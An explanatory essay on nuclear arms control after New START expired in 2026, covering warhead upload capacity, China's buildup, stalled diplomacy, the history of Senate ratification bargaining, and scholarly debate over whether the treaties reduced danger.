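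Both countries could exceed the old warhead limit without building new missiles. The table gives the Federation of American Scientists' estimates of how many warheads each could add.

| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 400 | about 400 |
| Submarine missiles | 400–500, or 800–900 at most | 200–300 |
| Bombers | up to 800 | hundreds |

Bombers are the quickest to arm because their weapons are stored at or near their bases and crews could load them within days or weeks. Submarines would have to return to port one at a time, which would take many months. Loading every submarine missile to capacity would also leave commanders unable to fire only a few warheads, so the lower submarine figure is more realistic. About half of the 400 Minuteman missiles could carry three warheads instead of one, which would double the Minuteman total to 800 warheads.

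The Navy could also reopen the four launch tubes it disabled on each of its 14 missile submarines to comply with New START, adding 56 tubes in total. In 2025, Congress set aside $62 million to begin the work after 1 March 2026. If all the tubes held missiles, the American total would rise from 659 deployed missiles and bombers to 715, above the old limit of 700.

Gottemoeller warned senators in February that Russia could "sprint ahead" if the United States started adding warheads. The estimates do not suggest that Russia has more room for extra warheads on its missiles than the United States does, so her warning makes sense only if Russia could add them faster.

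There is no public evidence that either side has started adding warheads to its missiles. Admiral Rich Correll, head of US Strategic Command, said in February that nothing had changed since the treaty expired and that adding warheads to ICBMs would be the president's decision, according to TWZ's *Number Of Nuclear Warheads New Sentinel ICBMs Will Carry*. In March the Air Force tested a Minuteman with two dummy warheads, but it had scheduled the test years earlier and had flown missiles with three in 2023 and 2024. In late November, Lewis still described the United States adding warheads as a future possibility.

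This evidence is stronger for the United States, where Congress has to fund such work, than for Russia. Kristensen and Korda's estimate of deployed warheads worldwide rose by about 100 during 2025, mainly because they reassessed how many Russia already had. They add that because the treaty has ended, researchers no longer get the official figures they used to check such estimates.

### China's arsenal and its refusal to negotiate

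Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, nearly three times as many as in 2020. China has built three large fields of missile silos and has more ICBM launchers than either the United States or Russia, but it keeps most of its warheads in storage, and perhaps 34 were deployed. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add them about four times as fast as it did in 2025, when Kristensen and Korda's figures show an increase of about 20.

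The Chinese government says that it will not join disarmament negotiations "at this stage" because its arsenal is so much smaller, and that the United States and Russia should make cuts first. This position is understandable as bargaining. China would take many years to reach an equal limit set near the American level, and a limit near the Chinese level would require cuts that neither the United States nor Russia will accept. Trump said after meeting Xi and Putin in November that it was hard for anyone with 4,000 weapons to agree to "give up half".

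China has also been unwilling to sustain talks on smaller steps. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear weapons in November 2023, but China suspended the talks in 2024 over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

### Diplomacy since the expiry

In January Trump had said he would make a deal with Russia without China if necessary, but by mid-February his officials were proposing talks among several nuclear powers. According to Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Ryabkov said in June that Moscow had noticed American signals about bilateral talks, but he wanted American policy toward Russia to change first. In August a source told Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals. Ryabkov repeated in October that the conditions for talks did not exist.

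On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO, Matthew Whitaker, said that a treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible (RIA Novosti). Three days later Trump, Xi and Putin issued their declaration in Shenzhen, which has two sentences on nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). The first repeats the three countries' January 2022 statement with Britain and France that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The second promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation but does not mention limits. Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. On 20 November Ryabkov said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States or among all three countries (Kommersant).

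Lewis suggests starting with a simpler step, in which each of the three countries would pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers. He estimates that China has about 490 and would have about 640 if it filled every silo, so no country would have to make cuts. The countries could count the launchers by satellite, without inspectors. But the pledge would not limit warheads, as Lewis admits, so China could still build toward equality with the others.

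Albertson (2026), in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't*, proposes almost the opposite. He wants a treaty between the United States and Russia with inspections and data on all their warheads, but with loose limits or none, so that the United States could respond to China. Each side would learn much more about the other's forces, but Russia would have to open its warhead storage sites, and it has not even let inspectors back into the missile bases that New START covered. Lewis's pledge requires less and would be easier to obtain.

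### Why nothing replaced the treaty

New START had to end in February 2026 because it allowed only one extension. The two governments could still have negotiated a successor or agreed to keep the limits informally.

The war in Ukraine largely explains why the United States and Russia did not negotiate a successor. The Biden administration offered talks without preconditions in 2023, and Russia rejected them while the United States was arming Ukraine. Ryabkov objected to what he called "compartmentalization", meaning discussing the weapons that worried Washington while ignoring Russia's other complaints. But the war was still going on when Putin made his offer in September 2025, so it does not explain why the informal arrangement failed.

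Russian noncompliance gave Washington a reason to hesitate over Putin's offer to continue the treaty's limits. Albertson calls the treaty a "hollow shell" after 2023, and the United States could no longer fully verify that Russia was keeping to the limits. But American intelligence had not found Russia exceeding them by a large amount, and the United States could have stopped observing them as soon as it did.

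Russia's new weapons probably mattered less. Putin had announced them in 2018, and the United States still extended the treaty in 2021. Kristensen and Korda think that Burevestnik is several years from deployment. The American demand that a future treaty cover these weapons makes one harder to negotiate, but they posed little danger during the one year for which Putin proposed to keep observing the limits.

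China's growth and American politics better explain Trump's silence. Even under Biden, a White House official said in June 2024 that the United States might need more deployed warheads in the coming years. Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, argued that New START belonged to a "bygone era" and pointed to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *Farewell to arms control*. Trump also wanted his own agreement that included China. In Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026), Russia's ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, accused Washington of letting the treaty lapse because it was ready to use its ability to add warheads quickly. American officials did say they wanted to keep this option, but Russia has a similar ability, and the United States had not visibly used its own by early December.

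## The US Senate and domestic opposition to the treaties

Any treaty to replace New START would need the votes of two-thirds of the US senators present. The Senate has never voted down a strategic arms treaty with Moscow, but presidents have often had to agree to new weapons, larger budgets or changes of personnel to win its approval.

### The votes

If all 100 senators vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. A president therefore almost always needs support from the other party, and the last few senators to commit can ask for something in return. Congress can also approve an agreement by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did with the Interim Agreement of 1972. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz compiled most of the figures below in *The Ratification Premium* (2018).

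| Agreement | President who signed | Year of vote | Senate vote | Republican senators in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Nixon | 1972 | 88–2 | 98% |
| Interim Agreement | Nixon | 1972 | 88–2 (House: 329–7) | 100% |
| SALT II | Carter | – | Never voted on | – |
| INF Treaty | Reagan | 1988 | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I | George H. W. Bush | 1992 | 93–6 | 88% |
| START II | George H. W. Bush | 1996 | 87–4 | 91% |
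| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush | 2003 | 95–0 | 100% |
| New START | Obama | 2010 | 71–26 | About a third |

Republican presidents signed all the agreements that passed the Senate easily, while Democrats signed the two that met serious opposition there, SALT II and New START. New START received 71 of the 97 votes cast, six more than the 65 it needed.

### What Nixon paid in 1972

In January 1972 the White House was hearing that no more than twenty senators would oppose a SALT agreement. Nixon wanted an overwhelming vote anyway, because it would make him look like a statesman in an election year. He had little interest in the terms, and told Kissinger on 6 May that he "couldn't care less about it", according to Kieninger.

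The Joint Chiefs made a late demand for new weapons, and the administration agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Kreps and colleagues doubt that this was much of a concession. Nixon had asked for more Trident money before the summit, and Kissinger later wrote that the administration was "determined to do anyway" what the Chiefs wanted. Neither weapon violated the Interim Agreement, which did not cover bombers and expired before the first Trident submarine was ready. But in the 1980s those submarines, by then called the Ohio class, brought the United States to the SALT II limits.

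Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, spoke for the critics in both parties. Nixon backed Jackson's amendment calling for equal numbers in any later treaty, and Jackson accepted that promise instead of insisting on changes to the agreement itself. The amendment helps explain why Ford held out for equal ceilings at Vladivostok in 1974. The equality was nominal, since the ceilings allowed the United States more missiles and bombers than it planned to have.

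The administration also replaced many senior officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Gerard Smith, who had argued for a MIRV ban, left in early 1973, and Fred Iklé succeeded him. General Royal Allison, who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the SALT delegation, lost his post to Edward Rowny, an ally of Jackson. Kreps and colleagues call the changes at the agency a "purge" that was meant partly to placate hawks but also suited Nixon.

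Jackson's side objected to how the United States had negotiated as well as to the numbers. At a closed hearing Jackson held in July 1972, published in the U.S. Senate's *International Negotiation* (1973), William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the SALT delegation, complained that the Americans had treated the talks as a seminar. He said government departments bargained with each other until they agreed on a position, then presented it to the Soviets as an opening offer, which left nothing to trade. He also said the Soviets had reason to wait for more concessions because the Americans were in a hurry to finish. Van Cleave thought the few proposals the Soviets were sure to refuse, such as MIRV limits, were probably meant to show Congress and the public that the government had tried.

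The 1970 MIRV offer fits this description. But the Americans later asked for four ABM sites to the Soviets' one, the kind of inflated demand he thought they hardly ever made.

Nitze, then a member of the delegation, had a different objection. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought Congress would stop paying for Safeguard after an interim agreement, leaving the United States with nothing to offer for cuts in heavy Soviet missiles. He had lobbied for Safeguard in 1969 with the help of Richard Perle, a graduate student who later joined Jackson's staff, and the program survived by one vote. Congress did close Safeguard, and the Soviet Union kept all its heavy missiles until START I.

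### Carter's bargain with Nunn

In November 1978 Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that Carter would have to win over 20 of 24 undecided senators to get SALT II approved. The White House hoped that Senator Sam Nunn, a Democrat respected on military matters, would persuade them. In return for his support, Nunn wanted a larger defense budget. In August 1979 he and two colleagues asked for real growth of at least 4 to 5 percent a year, compared with the 3 percent Carter had proposed.

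Carter resisted the proposed increase in defense spending because inflation was high and the Pentagon itself had not asked for so much. Three senators who favored arms control also warned him against adding weapons that the treaty did not cover. On 12 December he announced an increase of about 4 percent, which was most of what he had been asked for, but he received nothing in return. Five days later Nunn joined the nineteen senators who wrote to Carter with their concerns, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan then ended any chance of a vote on the treaty.

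### The condition of 1988

The Senate approved the INF Treaty in May 1988 with a condition that grew out of Reagan's reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty. Senators did not want a later president to interpret a treaty differently from how officials had explained it when asking for their votes. The condition required the United States to interpret the INF Treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time of approval, based on the text and on what the administration had told senators. A president who wanted a different interpretation would need new Senate approval or an act of Congress. Reagan objected that a Senate resolution could not change the president's constitutional powers, but he ratified the treaty.

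The condition gave senators a reason to question officials closely, because their answers would now matter. It changed nothing about the missiles and required no new weapons. That month Senate leaders also postponed the debate until American and Soviet officials had settled in writing several disputes about inspections. The delay is the clearest case of senators improving a treaty's verification.

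### $85 billion for New START

The Obama administration expected New START to pass about as smoothly as the Moscow Treaty had. But the treaty needed at least nine Republican votes, and most Republican senators looked to Jon Kyl of Arizona for guidance, who had long opposed arms control treaties. Administration officials contacted Kyl at least thirty times between August 2009 and November 2010.

When Obama submitted New START in May 2010, he promised $80 billion over ten years for nuclear modernization. After Republicans gained seats in November, he added $4.1 billion, bringing the total to about $85 billion. He also assured the Senate in a letter that the treaty would not limit American missile defenses. Kyl withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the promises in place and turned to Bob Corker, a Tennessee Republican, who backed the treaty.

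Most of the $85 billion was for the laboratories and factories that maintain and rebuild warheads. It supported both the deployed warheads that the treaty limited and the stored ones that it did not. The funding promise was hard to enforce, since Congress gave the program less than planned in the next budget.

### Do hawks win approval more easily?

Hawks are leaders who favor confrontation and military strength, while doves favor compromise. Many political scientists think a hawk can sell an agreement more easily because voters assume he would not make one unless it was safe. The usual example is Nixon's visit to China in 1972.

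Kreps and colleagues put this idea into a formal model of treaty ratification. Each politician values an outcome as

(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

where m is the share of national resources spent on the military and f is the rival's share. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the rivals compete for, multiplied by g, which is higher for hawks. The table applies the formula to invented numbers.

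| | No treaty (15% against 10%) | Both sides cut (10% against 5%) | The rival cheats (10% against 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, g = 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Dove, g = 0.4 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 1.10 |

A hawkish president loses if the rival cheats, so less informed senators can infer from his signature on a treaty that he expects the rival to comply. They learn nothing from a dove's signature, because he wanted to spend less anyway and gains a little even if the rival cheats.

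A dovish president therefore needs an endorsement from a senator who understands the subject and would never support an unsafe treaty. Such senators tend to be hawks, and they want more military spending outside the treaty in return. In the model, an endorsement is still informative when everyone knows that the president made concessions to get it, because the senator would have demanded more for a bad treaty. Kreps and colleagues conclude that doves can get treaties approved but have to concede more than hawks do, a difference they call the ratification premium.

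This last step requires other senators to know how much the endorser values the payment. Corker's state, Tennessee, is home to the Y-12 plant, which makes uranium parts for warheads, so he had a local reason to want the money. Other senators could not easily tell whether the amount he sought reflected the treaty's risks or Tennessee's interests.

The historical evidence consists of two pairs of treaties, the SALT agreements and the treaties of 2002 and 2010. The second pair is more closely matched, but there were other reasons for the different results. By 2010 Russia had invaded Georgia, Democrats and Republicans were further apart, and New START had a new inspection system for senators to examine. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that partisan opposition and sincere hawkishness produce the same behavior, so four cases cannot show how much of the opposition Obama faced was because he was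 a dove and how much was because he was a Democrat.

Survey experiments can separate the effect of a president's party from the effect of his reputation as a hawk or a dove. In April and May 2017, Mattes and Weeks (2018) asked a representative sample of 1,200 Americans about a fictional president in 2027, randomly described as a hawk or a dove and as a Republican or a Democrat. Half the respondents read that he had withdrawn troops from the Arctic and canceled exercises there to improve relations with China, and the rest read that he had changed nothing. The withdrawal raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. If China responded well, the hawk became more popular than if he had done nothing, while the dove still lost support. Respondents were more confident that the policy was in the national interest when it came from a hawk, and they saw him as more moderate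 for trying it.

These effects are large, but they concern a unilateral troop withdrawal and the opinions of ordinary citizens, who pay little attention to treaties. In a Pew survey just before the New START vote, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it. Public opinion has not been the main obstacle to ratification.

### Officers, designers and the Duma

Soviet leaders had no independent legislature to persuade, but they needed the cooperation of the armed forces and the arms industry. The military controlled information about Soviet weapons, and diplomats who lacked it could hardly challenge the officers' advice. During the early SALT talks, General Nikolai Ogarkov took an American delegate aside and asked the Americans not to discuss details of Soviet forces in front of Soviet civilians.

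Soviet missile designers competed for contracts and had patrons in the leadership. In 1969 Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei fought over whose bureau would build the next light ICBM. The government eventually approved both missiles, the SS-17 and the SS-19. Like Nixon's promises to the Joint Chiefs, this satisfied powerful institutions by giving them more weapons. The SS-19 later caused one of the worst disputes about the Interim Agreement.

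Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that the hawk's advantage depends on elections. An autocrat does not have to convince voters, and the officials who can restrain him know too much about foreign affairs to need a hawk's reassurance. An autocratic dove can therefore act on his preferences and push hard-liners aside, which also makes him an attractive partner for a foreign government. Gorbachev's treatment of his senior officers over the Oka missile fits this argument well. Goldfien's other case, the peace between Israel and Egypt in the late 1970s, also paired an elected hawk with an autocratic dove. Because both cases succeeded, they cannot show that other pairings do worse.

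After 1991 Russian presidents needed only a simple majority in the Duma to ratify a treaty, but a hostile Duma could delay ratification. It held up START II for years and then made its approval conditional on the ABM Treaty. In March 2003 it postponed its vote on the Moscow Treaty because of the American invasion of Iraq, then approved the treaty two months later. Senators mostly demanded spending from their own president, while the Duma tried to change American policy and had less success, because the United States left the ABM Treaty and invaded Iraq anyway.

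### Lost treaties or better terms?

SALT II is the clearest case of a treaty that opposition may have defeated. The political scientist Dan Caldwell, whom Kreps and colleagues cite, believes the Senate would have approved it in the second half of August 1979, before the dispute over the Soviet brigade in Cuba. The treaty's failure did limited harm because both governments mostly observed it anyway. The main loss was the cut in Soviet forces that it would have required.

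The evidence that opposition produced better treaties is strongest for the INF Treaty, where senators got the inspection disputes settled before they voted, and weak for the later treaties. Senator John Kerry called the Moscow Treaty, which had no inspections of its own, "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered". The Senate voted 50 to 45 against his attempt to strengthen its verification, then approved the treaty unanimously. New START had much stronger inspections, but 26 senators voted against it. Senators' demands did more to increase military spending than to improve verification.

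Kreps and colleagues expected growing polarization to make ratification harder and to push Democratic presidents toward agreements that don't need a Senate vote. Putin's 2025 offer to keep New START's limits informally would not have needed one either. Two groups that support arms control commissioned a poll of 1,000 registered voters early in 2026, and 85 percent of Trump's voters wanted him to accept the offer (NTI's *Americans Across Party Lines Want the U.S. to Keep Nuclear Limits*). Trump had a reputation as a hawk and did not need the Senate's approval, yet he let the offer lapse.

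## Whether the treaties reduced danger or recorded existing plans

Judging the treaties means asking separately whether they changed the size of the forces, made a first strike less attractive, saved money, or improved what each side knew about the other. The evidence is strongest that they improved knowledge and weakest that they saved money. Most limits allowed roughly what the two governments already planned to have, but a few, such as the INF ban and START I's limit on heavy missiles, removed weapons that their owners had built at great expense and meant to keep.

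### Ceilings and plans

The table compares the main limits with the forces that each side had deployed, planned or considered beforehand.

| Limit | Earlier forces or plans | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty: two sites each | Twelve planned American sites, which Congress would not fund; a Soviet system already cut back | Little at first |
| Interim Agreement: 62 modern Soviet submarines | 80 to 85 possible within five years | Probably slowed Soviet construction |
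| Interim Agreement: 1,710 American launchers | No new launchers possible before 1978 | None |
| SALT II: 2,250 missiles and bombers | 1,976 in the American plan of 1974; 2,504 Soviet in 1979 | None on the United States; the Soviet Union never made the cut |
| SALT II: ten warheads on the SS-18, six on the SS-19 | Soviet studies of versions with 38 and 18 | Possibly large |
| INF Treaty: none | 572 new American missiles planned; 654 Soviet SS-20s built | Eliminated both |
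| START I: 154 heavy ICBMs | 308 Soviet | Halved the force |
| START I: ten cruise missiles counted per American bomber | About 3,000 wanted, of which 1,500 would count | Little |
| Moscow Treaty: 1,700 to 2,200 warheads | The same range, announced by Bush six months earlier | None on the United States |
| New START: 700 deployed missiles and bombers | 812 American and 494 Russian in 2012 | Cuts for the United States only |

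Estimates of a treaty's effect can depend on whether they use American forecasts or Soviet plans. In 1981 and 1982, American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have about 10,000 ICBM warheads by 1988 if it ignored SALT II. It had about 6,500 in 1990, so by that forecast the treaty prevented some 3,500. But the Soviet records that Podvig studied show that around 1970 planners had already set a goal of 6,200 to 6,500 warheads by the early 1980s and meant to stay there. SALT II later allowed 6,152 on MIRVed ICBMs alone, so its ceilings prevented almost none of the deployment the Soviet Union had planned.

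Podvig allows one possible exception, the cap on warheads per missile. If the Soviet Union had put the 38-warhead version in all 308 of its SS-18 silos, those missiles alone would have carried 11,704 warheads instead of 3,080. But he says the designers may have dropped that version simply because it was impractical.

American analysts gave arms control somewhat more credit. In April 1989 they reviewed their past forecasts in a paper reprinted in the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*. Ten of the 17 Soviet weapons whose entry into service they had predicted since 1970 arrived later than expected. They gave three reasons for the errors: technical trouble, American misunderstanding of what the Soviet military wanted, and Soviet decisions to slow some programs to stay within treaty limits. The summary does not name the programs or estimate how much each reason mattered,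 so Podvig's documents are better evidence on ICBM numbers.

Forecasts are a poor guide to what would have happened without a treaty. An essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* points out that American estimates rarely treated Soviet programs as possible reactions to American ones. If SALT had collapsed, both sides could have changed their plans. Officials who expect a treaty may also write plans to fit it. This is less likely for the Soviet warhead goal, which dates from before the SALT II talks had produced any limits.

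### Stockpiles and the end of the Cold War

The Federation of American Scientists estimates that world stockpiles peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and now stand at roughly 12,000. Most of this decline, which supporters of arms control often cite, was in warheads that the treaties did not limit. Under START I's rules, the United States and the Soviet Union declared a total of 20,834 deployed strategic warheads in 1990. In their last New START declarations, in September 2022, the United States and Russia reported 2,969. Even if the treaties caused this entire reduction of about 18,000, it accounts for less than a third of the worldwide decline. The two treaties counted bombers differently, so the comparison is rough.

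The remaining reductions were mostly in stored weapons and in shorter-range ones like those withdrawn in 1991, whose numbers no treaty limited.

Just Security argues that deep cuts came only as the Cold War was ending, and that treaties "follow geopolitics; they do not override it". The dates mostly support this. But the Soviet Union and the United States settled START I's main numerical limits in October 1986 and signed the INF Treaty in 1987, when Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan and Germany was divided. Gorbachev's new policy made both the treaties and the end of the Cold War possible, so it is hard to say how far he would have cut the Soviet arsenal without an American promise to do the same.

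The treaty process may even have kept US strategic forces from shrinking further in the 1990s, because Congress barred cuts below START I levels while START II was pending.

### Whether a first strike became less attractive

Schelling came to think negotiators had lost sight of this question. Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (2013) quotes his 1985 essay of the same name, in which he called the proposals and negotiations on offensive weapons "mostly mindless, without a guiding philosophy". He thought governments were trying to match each other's numbers, whether or not the weapons were worth having. He wanted to limit weapons by their character, keeping those that could neither be destroyed in a surprise attack nor be used to carry one out. He regarded the ABM Treaty as both the high point and the end of successful arms control.

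Events after 1972 support his view. Counting each warhead on multiple-warhead missiles separately, the Soviet Union had about 1.2 ICBM warheads for each American ICBM in 1970 and 5.7 in 1980. Freezing launchers without limiting warheads therefore made the problem worse than no freeze would have, because without one a country could have built more silos and spread its missiles out. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a history of the START talks, notes that Schelling recognized this himself.

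In Arms Control Wonk, Michael Krepon agreed with Schelling about counterforce weapons but defended the attention to numbers. He argued that numbers show whether two countries are expanding, maintaining or reducing their arsenals, and that progress on them helps sustain the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He blamed the result on weapons laboratories, armed services and missile factories, which he said had more influence over governments than strategists did.

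Other historians doubt that American officials were pursuing stability. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, John Maurer distinguishes agreements that aim at disarmament, stability or advantage over the rival, and argues that the ABM Treaty served all three purposes. The political scientist Brendan Green makes a similar case in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). In this view, the United States used SALT to cap the missile launchers that the Soviet Union could build quickly, but left both sides free to compete in accuracy and other technology, where the United States expected to win.

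*Negotiating Primacy* extends the argument to START I. The two sides began far apart on space weapons, heavy ICBMs, sea- and air-launched cruise missiles, and mobile ICBMs. The Soviet Union largely got its way only on mobile ICBMs. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure". An internal Soviet analysis expected the treaty's limit of 6,000 counted warheads per side to allow the United States 8,336 actual warheads and the Soviet Union 7,380. The United States also kept its accurate Trident II missile.

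The imbalance mattered because Soviet forces were more vulnerable to attack. By an American estimate for 1980, the Soviet Union had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs, most of them in silos at known locations. The United States had 24 percent on ICBMs and half on submarines. By Podvig's account, the number of Soviet ICBMs able to survive an American attack fell steadily after 1979 as American missiles improved, and no treaty stopped that decline.

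Two provisions did make a first strike harder. The ABM Treaty kept either side from building a defense against the few missiles that would survive a first strike. START I permitted mobile ICBMs, which the United States had originally wanted to ban. American officials complained privately that they had "no ability to effectively target" such missiles. By Schelling's reasoning, that was a good argument for allowing them. In December 1988 the CIA expected mobile weapons to make up well over half of the Soviet intercontinental force by the late 1990s. The Soviet Union had started its mobile missile programs for its own reasons, so START I contributed only by letting them continue.

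START I also cut the warheads on heavy Soviet missiles from 3,080 to 1,540, leaving about 1.5 for each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos, when planners usually wanted two. Other Soviet ICBMs could have made up the difference, but that would have used up more of a shrinking total of warheads.

None of this shows that anyone came closer to launching an attack or was held back from one. Calculations of how many missiles would survive an attack estimate only the best result an attacker could have hoped for.

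### Money

The treaties did not visibly reduce military budgets during the Cold War. A 1981 assessment in the CIA collection found that Soviet military spending had nearly doubled in real terms since 1965 and consumed over an eighth of national output. The buildup had continued at a steady pace through détente and SALT. These figures cover tanks, ships and troops as well as missiles, so the treaties may still have saved money on strategic weapons, but any such savings went to other forces.

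US presidents often won support for treaties by agreeing to new weapons or larger budgets. The ABM Treaty has the strongest claim to have saved money, since it ruled out the city defense that McNamara had priced at up to $40 billion, but Congress was already refusing to pay for a much smaller system. Kenneth Adelman, Reagan's arms control director, wrote in *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* that liberals were disappointed because the arms race was as wasteful as ever, and conservatives because the Soviet buildup continued.

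### What each side learned about the other

Defenders of the treaties often reply to critics that they made the rival more predictable. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START, the INF Treaty and two agreements on conventional forces with this effect. Military planners who can rule out the worst case have less reason to prepare for it.

The CIA's review provides a rare test of whether the treaties did more than record existing plans. After failing to foresee the surge in Soviet ICBMs, American analysts became very uncertain about where it would end. By 1971 the expected SALT ceiling on launchers and bombers had become what the review calls the "governor" of their forecasts. Throughout the 1970s, forecasts that assumed Soviet compliance correctly predicted the number of launchers and bombers.

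The analysts were much worse at predicting what the treaties did not limit. In 1975 they predicted that the Soviet Union would replace more than 90 percent of its missiles and bombers by 1985, but it replaced less than 60 percent. Every annual estimate from 1974 to 1986 overestimated the pace of replacement, even in its lowest forecast. The mid-1980s estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict* again predicted that nearly all of the force would be new within about ten years. Forecasts of total warheads from 1970 to 1977 were fairly accurate, partly because two errors canceled out. Analysts expected new missiles too soon, and they expected submarine missiles to carry about half as many warheads as they eventually did.

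The treaties improved knowledge of what they counted, but they did little to calm the fears about accuracy and modernization that drove the American debate over vulnerability. The record is also one-sided, because no comparable Soviet review of forecasts about American forces is known.

Inspection later extended this knowledge to individual missiles. By 2010, American and Russian officers had been visiting each other's bases for more than twenty years, so the New START negotiators could adapt procedures both sides had already tried. After 2023, without the knowledge from inspections, the State Department could no longer tell whether Russia was always within the warhead limit.

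### Why so few agreements exist

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued more broadly in *House of Cards* (1992) that arms control works only between countries that don't need it, because the hostility that makes war possible also prevents useful agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, adds that Washington becomes so attached to the process that it hesitates to act on violations. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, warns against expecting limits to solve the problem of deterring Russia and China together.

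Gray's claim fits the collapse of New START and the deep cuts of the Gorbachev years. It fits the 1972 agreements less well, because the two countries signed them while backing opposite sides in Vietnam. A follower of Gray could answer that those agreements demanded little. But no treaty could count against the theory if every modest one is considered useless and every ambitious one is taken as proof that the danger had already passed.

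In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals seldom save money on weapons by agreeing to the result that an arms race would produce anyway. Fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a country can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. They argue that such agreements are rare because inspectors may also see things that help the other side fight.

In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other watches it. A deal has to meet two conditions. The watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating that the first state does not try it. If one ignores the discounting of future gains, this condition is:

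(p + d × (1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − k

Here d is the chance of detecting an attempt to cheat in a given period, and p is the chance that the attempt succeeds in that period. S is the total the deal saves the two states, G is what successful cheating gains compared with being punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

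The other condition is that inspections must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by attacking or outbuilding its rival than by keeping the deal. Since the first condition sets a minimum level of openness and this one sets a maximum, no deal is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

If p is 10 percent, S is 20, G is 80 and k is 2 (all invented numbers), the chance of detection must be at least 22 percent. If G doubles to 160, the chance of detection must be at least 67 percent. If any inspection that would catch more than half of all attempts to cheat would also expose the inspected country to attack, a deal is possible in the first case but not in the second. If inspections gave away nothing of military value, some level of monitoring would always be enough, however tempting it was to cheat.

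The model implies that a ban can need closer monitoring than a ceiling, because a few hidden weapons matter more when the other side has none. The INF Treaty avoided this problem, partly because a few hidden missiles would have given either side little advantage while both countries kept thousands of other warheads.

Coe and Vaynman apply the model to several periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks were. For the Cold War, they compare the failed freeze proposal of 1964 with SALT I, and the failed INF talks of the early 1980s with the treaty of 1987.

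One explanation for SALT I's success is that satellites let each side count launchers without inspectors. This explains well why the agreement covered silos and submarines instead of the missiles themselves. It explains the timing less well, because the Soviet Union caught up in ICBMs over the same years that satellites improved, so the timing cannot show which change mattered more.

MIRVs are harder for Coe and Vaynman's model to explain. Each side could detect the other's flight tests from outside its territory, so under the model a test ban seems possible without inspectors, yet Nixon and Kissinger insisted on inspections. Coe and Vaynman respond to such cases by arguing that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it cheaply through a deal. But the Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a deal that kept it from catching up.

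Coe and Vaynman argue that both sides in the INF negotiations first thought inspections too dangerous and later found a safer method. The United States had proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them at its own weapons plants. For the Soviet missile factory, the Americans devised a sensor that could recognize a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders also concluded that their officers were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military strength.

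This accounts for the form of the inspections and for some of the late bargaining over them. It does not explain the breakdown of talks in 1983, when the Soviet delegation left because American missiles were arriving in Europe. Gorbachev's arrival also changed Soviet policy on much more than inspection. Vaynman has since given political change a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, her 2026 book argues that uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible.

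### What compliance and treaty counts can show

Governments kept most of the limits in these treaties most of the time, but this high compliance may reflect undemanding terms. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states tend to sign treaties that require little change. Agreements that require more create stronger reasons to cheat, so they need stronger enforcement.

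SALT II fits this argument closely, since both governments mostly kept to its limits while doing so required little sacrifice. The INF Treaty and START I are the main evidence against the argument, because both countries destroyed large numbers of weapons under them and met the deadlines. Those treaties also had by far the most inspections, as Downs and his colleagues would expect. But the Soviet economy was failing at the time, and Moscow might have scrapped many of the weapons anyway.

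In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) classified 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40 percent of the agreements had no oversight. Seventeen new agreements with independent verification appeared in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. They conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. Coe and Vaynman's model implies nearly the opposite, that good enough monitoring makes trust unnecessary.

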